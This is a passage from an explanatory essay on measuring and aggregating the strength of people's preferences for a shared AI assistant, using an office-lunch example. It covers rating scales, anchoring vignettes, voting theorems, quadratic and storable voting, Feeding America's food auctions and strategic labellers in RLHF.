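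Developers could check such signals against choices that require users to give something up. After Ana makes several edits, the assistant could occasionally ask which one she would keep if she could keep only one. If she usually picked the edit she had spent longest on, editing time would be a fair guide to the order of her preferences. Response times passed tests of this kind in the laboratory but failed with real annotators, so a signal that works in one product may need testing again in the next.

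Even a signal that passed could mislead over time. If Dev asks for Thai every day for a month and always gets pizza, he will probably stop asking but go on wanting it for a long time.

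## Can people report how strongly they care?

The assistant could also ask each of the five colleagues to rate every meal from 0 to 10, and it would then add up each meal's ratings. Governments, doctors and companies routinely collect ratings like these on life satisfaction, pain and customer service.

Adding up ratings requires each person's scale to have equal steps, so that going from 2 to 3 represents the same change in feeling as going from 8 to 9. It also requires people to share a scale, so that a given rating represents the same feeling whoever gives it. Either condition can hold without the other. All five colleagues could share a scale on which a step near the bottom represents a different change in feeling from a step near the top. Ana and Dev could each use equal steps but still be on different scales, because Dev's steps are half the size of Ana's.

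When a person's steps are equal, we can write their rating as

$$r_i = a_i + b_i\,w$$

where $w$ is the strength of the feeling on a common scale, $a_i$ is the person's shift and $b_i$ is their stretch. Someone with a high shift gives high numbers to everything. Someone with a high stretch spreads their answers out. Ana's 8 means the same as Dev's 8 only if they have the same shift and the same stretch. For lunch, though, only the stretch matters, because a shift raises pizza and Thai equally.

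### What ratings predict

Some economists doubt that numerical ratings of feelings contain any information, since feelings have no units. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people's ratings predicted what they did next. They used surveys that had followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Participants rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health each year, and the researchers checked who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital over the following year.

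A single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, employment, family and education in 9 of 12 comparisons. Some of the margins were narrow. For moves in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the set of facts explained 8.9%. The margin was wider for job changes in the UK, at 4.4% and 2.0%. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction, which is roughly what would happen if the points on the scale were equally spaced.

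The study doesn't prove that the steps on the scale are equal, because a bend in how people report feelings could cancel an opposite bend in how they act on them. It also provides little evidence that different people use the scale the same way. Its main results compare each person with their own average, so they show that someone who drops from 8 to 6 becomes more likely to leave. Those results would look the same even if one person's 8 meant the same level of feeling as another's 6.

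### Are the steps equal?

Suppose ten people in each of two offices say whether they want a new canteen "not much", "fairly" or "very much", and we score the answers 0, 1 and 2. In the north office, all ten say "fairly", so the average is 1. In the south office, four say "not much", three say "fairly" and three say "very much", so the average is 0.9. If "very much" should count as 3, the south office's average rises to 1.2, above the north's. We can't determine from the answers which scoring is right.

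Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed how far this problem extends. People who give the same answer can also differ in how they feel, and the survey doesn't record by how much. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Let a group's curve have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If we relabel each level of happiness $h$ as $e^{ch}$, which keeps everyone in the same order but makes differences near the top larger, the group's average becomes

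$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The spread now affects the average. If one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the first is happier on the original scale, but the second is happier whenever $c$ is above 0.91. With $c$ at about that value, happiness is less lopsided than incomes are in the United States, so the relabelling is less extreme than it may sound. Whenever the two spreads differ, some relabelling of this kind, or its mirror image, reverses the order.

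In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the method to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability, and found that they could reverse the standard result in every one.

One reply uses response times, which tend to be shorter when a person's feeling is far from the boundary between two answers. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, consider a survey with only two answers, "happy" and "unhappy". Let $H_A(t)$ be the share of group A that has answered "happy" by time $t$, and $U_A(t)$ the share that has answered "unhappy". Group A is happier than group B under every possible relabelling if

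$$H_A(t) \ge H_B(t) \quad \text{and} \quad U_A(t) \le U_B(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Roughly speaking, group A must have more happy people at every strength of happiness, and fewer unhappy people at every strength of unhappiness.

Liu and Netzer tried this with about 8,000 people online. To allow for slow readers, they adjusted each person's response times by how long that person took to state their marital status. They could tell which group's average was higher in every comparison of satisfaction with work and social life, but in only some comparisons of overall happiness. When they added a middle answer, they could not tell which group's average was higher in any comparison, because someone in the middle who moves away from one boundary gets closer to the other.

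Liu and Netzer's method helps when the steps between answers are unequal, but it still assumes that everybody draws the line between "happy" and "unhappy" in the same place.

A more direct approach is to measure how uneven people's steps are. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to slide the numbers along a line until the spaces matched what they had meant. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a single step that covers the whole range. Among those who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average score was 0.17, and about 36% said they had intended equal steps.

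Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly uneven, but a scale on which five steps are three times as large as the other five would also score 0.17.

They then reanalysed 73 papers on well-being, containing more than 28,000 estimates. Relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates if it only had to preserve the order of the answers, and about 25% if the steps could also be no more uneven than people's typically are. Within that narrower range, almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings changed direction. However, the relative size of effects, such as how bad unemployment is compared with a loss of income, could change a lot. This is less reassuring for an assistant than for a happiness researcher, because the assistant already knows that Ana prefers pizza and Dev prefers Thai, and needs to know how strong their preferences are relative to each other.

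Unequal steps probably wouldn't change the result of the original lunch. Dev's and Eli's ratings run from 0 to 10, so each of their gaps covers the whole scale however the steps are spaced. Ana's, Ben's and Caro's gaps each cover three steps. If those were three of the large steps in the example above, each gap would be worth 4.5 points instead of 3. Ana, Ben and Caro would then lose 13.5 points in total from Thai, still less than the 20 that Dev and Eli would gain. But if Dev and Eli had rated Thai at only 5, the same unevenness could easily change the result.

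All of this assumes that 0 and 10 mean the same to everyone. Dev and Eli might just avoid the middle of a scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people answer life satisfaction questions with only a few favourite numbers, and that education predicts who does this, as does income to a lesser extent. A rating of 10 for Thai and 0 for everything else could come from a strong craving or from a habit of giving round answers.

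### Do people share a scale?

*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study of survey answers in Qatar, illustrates differences in scale use with the example of an economy that a Yemeni would call moderate and a Kuwaiti might consider destitute. Bond and Lang also tested whether groups use the happiness scale in the same way. Three possible answers have two boundaries between them, and a researcher needs both to set a zero and a unit for each group. A fourth answer adds a third boundary, which should then fall in the same place for every group if they share a scale. In every case they could test, it fell in different places, although the test relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution of happiness.

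In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed a correction that uses short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. For the lunch, it might work as follows:

1. Everyone reads about Sam, who would quite like noodles but will eat anything, and Pat, who has looked forward to curry all week.
2. Each colleague rates how much Sam and Pat care, and then how much they themselves care, on the same scale.
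3. The assistant ignores the numbers and records where each colleague falls relative to Sam and Pat.

Suppose Ana gives Sam 2, Pat 4 and herself 5, while Dev gives Sam 6, Pat 9 and himself 8. Dev rates himself higher than Ana rates herself, but she cares more than Pat and he cares less. In King and his colleagues' best-known example, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, and adjusting the ratings using the vignettes reversed the order.

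The method requires people to rate themselves by the same standard they apply to Sam and Pat, and it requires everyone to understand the descriptions in the same way. The economist Angus Deaton doubted both assumptions. Readers may fill in missing details from their own lives, so Dev might imagine that Pat has also skipped breakfast. People also differ in how much sympathy they have for a stranger. Placing people between vignettes ranks them but doesn't measure how far Ana is above Pat.

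Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, developed a version that estimates distances. They call their items calibration questions, because the right answer should be the same for everyone. Nine were vignettes, about topics such as memory and neighbourhood crime, and nine were pictures. For one set of pictures, people rated how dark a grey circle was, from 0 to 100. If one person rates a circle 80 and another rates the same circle 60, they probably use the numbers differently.

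The correction has three steps. First, average everyone's answers to each calibration question, which gives the common scale. Then plot one person's answers against those averages and fit a straight line, whose slope is that person's stretch. Finally, divide the person's gaps by the stretch. Suppose three circles have average ratings of 30, 50 and 70:

| | Ratings of the circles | Stretch | Reported gap between meals | Corrected gap |
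|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Caro, each | 38, 50, 62 | 0.6 | 30 | 50 |
| Dev and Eli, each | 20, 50, 80 | 1.5 | 100 | 67 |

With lunch also rated out of 100, Thai wins by 200 to 90 on the reported gaps, but pizza wins by 150 to 133 after the correction.

Differences of this size are realistic. Among the 3,358 online workers whom Benjamin and colleagues analysed, 95% had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6, so the same reported gap could represent feelings that differ by a factor of four. Shifts also varied, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisted when the researchers tested people again, typically seven weeks later.

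But Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals, which a lunch assistant would have to do. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error on one person's stretch was 0.27. If Ana's estimate is 0.6, her true stretch could easily be between 0.33 and 0.87, which puts her corrected gap between 34 and 91. Single answers also typically strayed about 16 points from what the person's own habits would predict. For these reasons, the researchers correct averages and other statistics for large groups, where the errors mostly cancel out. An assistant that works with the same people for months could do better by asking a few calibration questions every week, if they were willing to keep answering them.

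To test the correction, they asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. The two answers should match closely once differences in how people use the scale are removed. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the correction raised the match from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. Part of that improvement comes from removing random error.

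A later version of the study used a panel of about 10,000 Americans. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), the correction again improved the match, though less for height (from 0.49 to 0.60) than for weight (from 0.23 to 0.51). Before the correction, being unemployed went with the same drop in life satisfaction as losing about 80% of one's income. After it, the equivalent loss was about 70%. In the earlier study, a correction that pooled pictures and vignettes had barely changed the results for life satisfaction, so the choice of calibration questions matters.

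At the workshop, Kaiser described the difficulty of choosing between circles and vignettes. People probably see the same circle, but may not rate its darkness the way they rate their own lives. A vignette about life satisfaction is closer to the real question, but people may not picture the same life. Benjamin replied that filling in details from one's own situation does no serious harm unless readers ignore the vignette altogether. He and his colleagues estimated that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are general habits that carry over from one subject to another, and a correction based on circles can remove only that part.

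### How taste researchers found a common standard

Psychologists who study taste had met the same problem. A chemical called PROP is intensely bitter to some people and almost tasteless to others. Linda Bartoshuk, who named the most sensitive group "supertasters", noticed that ordinary labelled scales hid much of the difference between groups. She and her colleagues compared the labels to marks on an elastic ruler, because each person judged "very strong" against the tastes they knew. A supertaster who ticked "very strong" was therefore reporting a more intense experience than anyone else who ticked the same box.

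To solve this, the researchers had people rate tastes and sounds on a single scale. Suppose two people both rate a bitter drink at 60, but one rates a certain tone at 60 and the other rates it at 30. The first person finds the drink as intense as the tone, while the second finds it twice as intense. Comparing groups this way revealed the hidden difference, because supertasters matched bitterness to louder sounds than other people did.

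The method assumes that hearing is unrelated to taste, so that a tone sounds equally loud, on average, to supertasters and to everyone else. This is plausible for large groups but much less safe for two individuals, since one may have unusually sharp hearing. The method would also miss a person who felt everything more intensely, because the extra intensity would affect the tone and the drink alike. Jevons thought nobody could ever discover this difference between minds.

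Bartoshuk and her colleagues also built a scale that needs no tones. Its top label is "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", which stops people from stretching the scale to fit tastes alone. But the label works only if the groups being compared can imagine equally strong sensations. Hausman's scale, which runs from the worst to the best thing a person can imagine, has a similar weakness.

An assistant could borrow the idea by asking each person how long a delay on the journey home would annoy them as much as missing their preferred lunch. If Dev says 30 minutes and Ana says 10, he appears to care three times as much. But a delay is a worse standard than a tone because, like waiting for lunch, it is much harder on some people than on others. These differences might average out among thousands of people, but in a group of five, one person in a hurry could decide the result.

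### How strongly people word their wishes

Most users of a shared assistant would write "I'd love Thai" rather than give a number. Such words also form a scale, and people use it differently for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

Status is one. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that people soften a request according to how risky it is socially:

$$\text{risk} = \text{distance} + \text{power} + \text{size of the request}$$

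Distance is how well the two people know each other, and power is the listener's power over the speaker. An intern should therefore write "Thai could be nice, if that works for everyone" where a manager writes "Let's get Thai". In 2013, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found a similar effect among Wikipedia editors, whose requests to other editors became less polite after they were elected administrators. The last term, the size of the request, creates a further problem for anyone who reads intensity from tone, because people may word a large request more gently than a small one.

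Culture also affects how directly people ask for things. When the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues compared how students in several countries phrased the same requests, speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct and speakers of Australian English the least. The effect of sex seems to be smaller. A 2011 meta-analysis by Campbell Leaper and Rachael Robnett found that women used slightly more tentative language than men, by about 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, so an assistant that assumed all women understated their wishes would be wrong about many of them.

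Software can estimate how intense a text sounds. In a 2018 competition on emotion in tweets, the best system's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with those of human readers. But the readers were judging strangers' tweets, so they would have missed the same things the software missed. If people read an Australian's polite request as a weak preference, a system that matched their ratings perfectly would make the same mistake. The travel benchmark that scores "must" and "prefer" also can't show whether software detects how strongly people care, because its travellers are simulated.

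In a better test, people would privately record how much they cared, or make a choice that required giving something up, before they wrote to the assistant. Researchers could then check whether a model could infer from the message how much each person cared, and whether it underestimated this more for some groups than for others. An assistant serving a particular office could also compare the style of each message, and the number of messages, with what is usual for that sender.

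These differences are all sincere. Someone who writes "must" about every lunch may not be trying to gain anything, just as someone who calls a grey circle very dark is not. Deliberate overstatement needs other remedies, because a person who exaggerates only about lunch will still rate the circles honestly. Someone who understood the correction could even exploit it by rating every circle close to 50. The assistant would conclude that they use only a narrow part of the scale, and would magnify their lunch preferences to compensate.

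## What happens when users gain by exaggerating?

Under range normalisation, the five colleagues order Thai food by 3.2 to 3, and Ana can reverse that by herself. If she scores Thai at 0 instead of 2, its total falls to 2.8 and pizza wins. She then gets a lunch she values at 5 instead of 2, while the group's total on the original scores falls by 11 points. Any score below 1 for Thai would change the result, so she doesn't have to misstate the order of her preferences.

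Dev and Eli can't exaggerate in response, because their gaps between Thai and pizza already fill the whole scale. If Ben and Caro copy Ana, pizza wins by 3 to 2, the same result as a simple vote. If Ben and Caro stay honest, each of their gaps counts for 0.6 while Ana's counts for 1. Without a fixed scale, Dev could claim 100 and Ana could claim 1,000.

Variance normalisation shrinks the scores of anyone who spreads them out, but people can still exploit it by changing their scores for options that won't win. Under this rule, pizza narrowly beats Thai with the original scores, 4.38 to 4.24. If Dev pretends to like salad and scores it at 5, his standard deviation falls, his normalised gap between Thai and pizza grows from 2.12 to 2.45, and Thai wins.

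### What the theorems rule out

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that reasonable voting rules are almost never strategyproof. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states that at least one of three things is true of any rule that uses everyone's rankings to pick one option without chance: somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting, one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or the rule has at most two possible outcomes.

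Collecting more detailed input than rankings doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem that covers any procedure for turning people's actions into an outcome, including scores out of ten and pleading messages in a group chat.

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the meal you like less can only help it win. But to stay strategyproof, the rule has to ignore how strongly people prefer one meal to the other. Suppose Dev prefers Thai, and the assistant would order it if he rated his preference 10 but would order pizza if he rated it 1. If his true rating were 1, he would say 10. If nothing penalizes exaggeration, anyone else who would benefit from it can do the same.

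Using chance widens the range of possible rules slightly. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule based on rankings has to work like a lottery over schemes that each use only one person's ranking or choose only between two fixed options. For example, the assistant could draw one colleague's ballot at random and order their favourite, which would give the group pizza on 60% of days and Thai on 40%. It could also draw two meals at random and hold a vote between them. Gibbard called such schemes unattractive.

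The economist Aanund Hylland studied rules for choosing among three or more options when people report their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. He proved that if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, and an option that is everybody's favourite must always win, the only possible rule is to draw one person's ballot, with fixed chances for each person, and choose that person's favourite. Such a rule ignores how strongly people prefer their favourite to the other options. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof and describes 1,000 people who all have different favourites but the same second choice. Drawing a ballot would never select that second choice, however good a compromise it was.

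The theorems show that at least one opportunity to gain by lying exists, but not that such opportunities are common or that people notice them. They also assume that people could have any preferences at all over the outcomes. That assumption fails when outcomes include payments, because everyone would rather pay less.

### Paying for the loss you impose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, named after three economists, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss they impose on the others. If $x^*$ is the chosen option and $v_j(x)$ is what person *j* reports that option *x* is worth, person *i* pays

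$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the best the others could do if *i* had no say, and the second is what they actually get.

Suppose Eli is away, leaving Dev's gap of 10 for Thai against three gaps of 3 for pizza. Thai wins 10 to 9. Without Dev, the others would have had pizza and been a total of 9 points better off, so he pays 9 points and comes out 1 point ahead. If his true gap were 8 and he claimed 10, he would still win and pay 9, leaving him 1 point worse off than if he had told the truth. His report affects whether he wins, but not how much he pays if he does, which depends only on the others' reports.

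Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that honesty is always optimal under this rule when bidders act alone. They also explain why hardly anyone uses it for complicated auctions. One reason is that the seller may receive very little, but this isn't a problem for an office that isn't trying to make money from lunch. Another is that bidders can cheat by working together.

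When Eli comes back, Thai wins by 20 to 9. Neither he nor Dev pays anything, because Thai would still win by 10 to 9 if either one were absent. Now suppose their true gaps are only 3 each, so Thai should lose by 6 to 9. If both claim 10, Thai wins and neither of them pays. A single colleague with two accounts could do the same.

Ausubel and Milgrom give an equivalent example for radio licences. One company will pay $2 billion for a pair of licences, while two others will each pay only $0.5 billion for a single licence. If the two smaller bidders each offer $2 billion, they win the licences and pay nothing. This can't happen in auctions where every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but no such condition prevents it when people share a lunch, as Dev and Eli's trick shows.

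The payments also have to leave the group. If the assistant divided Dev's 9 points among Ana, Ben and Caro, they would have a reason to overstate their gaps to make him pay more. If the payments are in money, the rule measures willingness to pay, which is biased towards wealthier people.

### Votes at a rising price

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others developed in the 2010s, lets people buy as many votes as they like, but *n* votes cost $n^2$ credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, and the third 5 more.

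Let *v* be the gap between a person's two options, *q* the chance that one more vote changes the result, and $\lambda$ what a credit is worth to that person in other uses. Their expected benefit from buying *n* votes, minus the cost, is

$$q\,v\,n - \lambda n^2$$

This is highest when the benefit of a little more influence, $qv$, equals its cost, $2\lambda n$. So

$$n = \frac{q}{2\lambda}\,v$$

If *q* and $\lambda$ are the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensity. If $q/2\lambda$ is 1, for example, Dev and Eli each spend 100 credits on 10 votes, while Ana, Ben and Caro each spend 9 credits on 3 votes. Thai wins 20 to 9, as it would if the assistant knew the true gaps.

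Other pricing rules wouldn't make votes proportional to intensity. If every vote cost the same, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would want to keep buying, and the outcome would depend on who had the most credits. If *n* votes cost $n^3$ credits, votes would rise only with the square root of intensity.

The weakest assumption is that *q* is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on what they do. That may be roughly true in a large election, and economists' main results on the efficiency of quadratic voting concern large groups. It fails for five people choosing lunch. If Dev expects Eli to buy 10 votes, he expects Thai to win 10 to 9 without his help, so he can keep his 100 credits. If Eli reasons the same way, neither buys votes and pizza wins. Quadratic voting is therefore not strategyproof, though exaggerating does use up a lot of credits.

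The formula also requires a credit to be worth the same to everybody, which isn't the case if people buy credits with money. Organisers usually avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of artificial credits to spend on several decisions, but then a credit's value to each person depends on how much they care about the other decisions.

Suppose each colleague has 100 credits for two decisions, lunch and the time of the weekly meeting, and votes are equally likely to matter in both. Ana's gaps are 3 for lunch and 4 for the meeting. Her best plan is to buy 6 votes on lunch for 36 credits and 8 on the meeting for 64. In general, with a budget of *B*, the best number of votes on decision *k* is

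$$n_k = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{v_k}{\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_K^2}}$$

If Dev's gaps were 30 and 40, he would also buy 6 and 8 votes. He cares ten times as much as Ana about everything, but the factor of ten cancels out. Fay, who very slightly prefers pizza and doesn't mind when the meeting is, would spend all her credits on 10 votes for pizza. The budget measures how much lunch matters to a person compared with that person's other concerns. Equal budgets replace a comparison between people, so this is another form of normalisation, except that people reveal their priorities by giving something up.

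### Saving influence for the days that matter

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, are simpler. Each member of a committee gets a vote for every decision and can save votes for later. If Dev and Eli save their votes on Monday's lunch and each cast two on Tuesday, they win 4 to 3, provided Ana, Ben and Caro haven't saved any.

In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein analysed the more general idea of linking many decisions and limiting how often each person can claim to care a lot. Suppose Ana and Dev eat together for four days and always disagree. Each must mark exactly two days as important. If only one of them has marked a day, that person chooses. Otherwise, they toss a coin.

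| | Ana's gap | Dev's gap | Who chooses if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 1 | Ana |
| Tuesday | 1 | 9 | Dev |
| Wednesday | 9 | 9 | Coin toss |
| Thursday | 1 | 1 | Coin toss |

Together they can expect to gain 28 points, the most any method could achieve, compared with 20 if they tossed a coin every day. Ana also has no reason to lie. A mark always raises her chance of choosing by 50 percentage points, either from a coin toss to a certain win or from a certain loss to a coin toss. If she moved a mark from a day worth 9 to a day worth 1, she would lose 4.5 points and gain 0.5.

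If all of Dev's gaps were ten times larger, he would mark the same two days and get the same lunches. But the highest total would then come from letting him choose every day. The marks can't reveal this, because they only compare his days with each other.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, with suitable limits, linking decisions gets close to the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. Their proof assumes that the designer knows in advance how often people feel strongly, and that a person's feelings about one decision don't predict their feelings about the next. Neither assumption quite holds for lunch. If Dev has a bad month in which six days matter to him and his limit is four, he has to call two of them unimportant.

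### Do people use these systems as intended?

Laboratory evidence for budgets is fairly encouraging. Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested Jackson and Sonnenschein's idea in a voting game in which only the participants knew how much each outcome was worth to them. Without a limit on strong claims, people who faced a new partner each round overwhelmingly exaggerated. With that limit, they achieved almost all of the possible gains. People who played repeatedly with the same partner became more honest even without a limit, though the gains were smaller. Five colleagues who eat together every day may therefore lie less than the theory assumes.

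Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey ran a similar test of storable votes. Participants rarely found the ideal strategy, which is hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when more was at stake. That was enough to bring the group's earnings close to what theory predicted. In both experiments the researchers assigned the stakes as amounts of money, so they could check people's claims against a list of known values, which nobody has outside the laboratory.

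Researchers testing quadratic voting have had to use weaker checks. In a 2017 study of several thousand Americans, David Quarfoot and colleagues found that people who rated policy issues on an ordinal scale often chose the extremes, while people who had to buy votes from a fixed budget spread their answers out more. The budget may have reduced exaggeration, but the same pattern would appear if it only limited how many extreme answers people could give. In 2021, researchers at the University of Illinois used a better check. They asked people about several charitable causes, then gave them a chance to donate. Answers from quadratic voting matched the donations more closely than five-point ratings did.

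Casella and Luis Sanchez asked two samples of Californians about four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot. Storable votes and quadratic voting both let minorities win sometimes and raised the group's estimated welfare. The welfare estimates relied on people's own statements of how much each proposal mattered to them, so they have the usual limits of self-reported data.

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank more than 100 bills competing for limited funds. Each legislator had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. The exercise showed that busy politicians can use the method. It couldn't show whether their votes were proportional to how strongly they cared, because there was no independent measure of that.

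### Food banks that bid for food

The best field evidence comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue. Prendergast, who helped design the replacement, describes the queue's problems in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Feeding America knew little about what food banks already had, so it might offer potatoes to an Idaho food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes. A food bank that refused an offer still lost its place in the queue.

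Under the new Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency. Twice each weekday they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Every night, Feeding America returns the spent currency to all the food banks in proportion to local need, which it calculates mainly from the number of poor people in each area. Food banks can save currency, and the smaller ones can borrow it. Food banks can also earn currency by bidding negative amounts to take food that nobody wants.

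Food banks can spend the currency only in the auctions, so one that bids high for cereal today will have less to spend on pasta tomorrow. But the auctions aren't strategyproof, because winners pay their own bids and a food bank therefore does best by bidding somewhat less than a load is worth to it. Prendergast argued for charging winners the second-highest bid, which would have reduced the incentive to underbid, but the committee preferred the clarity of paying what you bid.

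*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks, which the designers had worried about most, obtained 72% more food per client than large ones, with little loss in nutrition. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. The system was still running in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

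A gain like this could come from several features of the system. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, tried to separate them using bids by 165 food banks in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017. He estimated how much each food bank wanted different kinds of food, then simulated the outcome under the old queue. The Choice System produced a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food, and on average 88% of food banks were better off. About 36% of the improvement came from letting food banks signal how strongly they wanted a load. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time, so that food banks knew what else was available before they decided. These figures depend on his model of bidding, since nobody ran the two systems side by side.

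Signalling intensity was therefore worth roughly 12% more food. But Feeding America sets the budgets by need, so the bids only show how each food bank wants to use its share, not which one cares most overall. Food banks also receive truckloads separately or agree to split them, whereas the colleagues all have to eat whatever wins.

### Manipulation by people who label training data

The people whose comparisons train an AI model can exaggerate too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each labeller's preferences and then combine them. It uses an example with two labellers and two possible answers. To make it concrete, suppose the first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

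| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeller | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second labeller | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value to the first labeller if they pretend to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after this pretence | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The model should learn to give answer A. But if the first labeller acts as though they dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the model learns to give answer B, which they prefer. Like Ana, the labeller gains by understating how much they value the compromise.

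Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the result almost worthless to everyone else. But they also use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that removes all incentive to lie, will sometimes deliver no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility, where *k* is the number of labellers (a fifth for five labellers).

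One proposed compromise estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each quality, such as brevity, and uses the median weight for each quality. If five labellers' weights are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the last labeller claims 90. Because the estimates contain errors, the method chooses whatever does best under the least favourable plausible medians. These errors leave a small incentive to lie, but the upper limit on that incentive halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

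The median protects against exaggeration by discarding most of the information about intensity. The colleagues' gaps in favour of pizza are 3, 3, 3, −10 and −10. Their average is −2.2, which favours Thai, but their median is 3, which favours pizza. Kleine Buening et al.'s guarantee of good results assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many labellers, so it is least reassuring when a minority cares intensely. It also assumes that the model can vary each quality independently, for example becoming briefer without becoming less warm, which rules out the kind of trade-off in their own example. The results are all mathematical, and real labellers may be more honest or less skilful than the theory assumes.

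Other strategyproof methods discard intensity more explicitly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such rule, which counts only the direction of each preference.

### What an assistant with a long memory could do

An office assistant that orders lunch every day is well suited to using a budget, because it makes many small decisions for the same people and can keep records. It could give each colleague four marks for every 20 lunches and count a marked vote double. On a day when only Dev and Eli use a mark, Thai wins 4 to 3. They could have Thai four days a month and would have to choose the days when they wanted it most.

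This works best if people's feelings vary. If Dev and Eli want Thai equally every day, the marks provide no information, and taking turns would give them more of it. Marks also cover only the decisions in the scheme. Like Fay with her credits, a colleague who cares only about lunch would have an advantage if the same budget also covered meeting times and the thermostat.

The assistant should collect the marks privately and reveal them together. Otherwise Ana could wait until Dev and Eli had used theirs and then add one of her own to force a tie. Feeding America uses sealed bids partly so that large food banks with staff to spare can't outbid smaller ones at the last minute. Even with secret marks, Ana, Ben and Caro could take turns using their combined 12 marks to force a tie on up to 12 of the 20 days, though they would have to guess which days to defend.

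The size of someone's budget must not depend on how strongly they say they feel. If the assistant gave Dev extra marks next month because he had pleaded for Thai this month, everyone would learn to plead. The assistant could still adjust budgets for reasons that people can't easily fake, as Feeding America does with local poverty. A committee there also hears appeals from food banks in exceptional circumstances, such as the closure of a big local factory. An office would need something similar for a colleague with a new medical diet, who shouldn't have to spend marks to get a meal they can eat.

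Quadratic voting would give finer information than marks, but it is more vulnerable to duplicate accounts. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If they could divide those credits among four accounts, they could buy 5 votes with each, or 20 in total. Friends can get a similar advantage by trading votes. Suppose Dev wants to spend all his credits on lunch and Eli all of his on the meeting time. If each instead spends half his credits on each decision, together they get about 14 votes on each instead of 10.

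In an office, the assistant can check accounts against a list of staff. Checking is much harder for a public model with millions of users, where one person may open many accounts and get a new budget with each. Developers could require proof of identity before counting anyone's preferences, but users would then have to give up some privacy.

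## Does training on human comparisons take intensity into account?

The developer of a shared model learns what people want from annotators' comparisons, which don't record how much anyone cared. Most users never show how much they care by bidding for influence over the model's behaviour or spending a budget of marks on it. Intensity can still affect the training, because people choose more reliably when they care more.

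Suppose a developer uses RLHF to train a model to suggest lunches. Three-fifths of the annotators have Ana's scores for pizza, Thai food and salad, and two-fifths have Dev's. First, the annotators pick one meal from each pair. The developer then gives every meal a reward *r*, using the rewards that make the Bradley-Terry formula fit the data best, as if one person had made all the choices. Finally, the developer trains the model to suggest meals with a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour.

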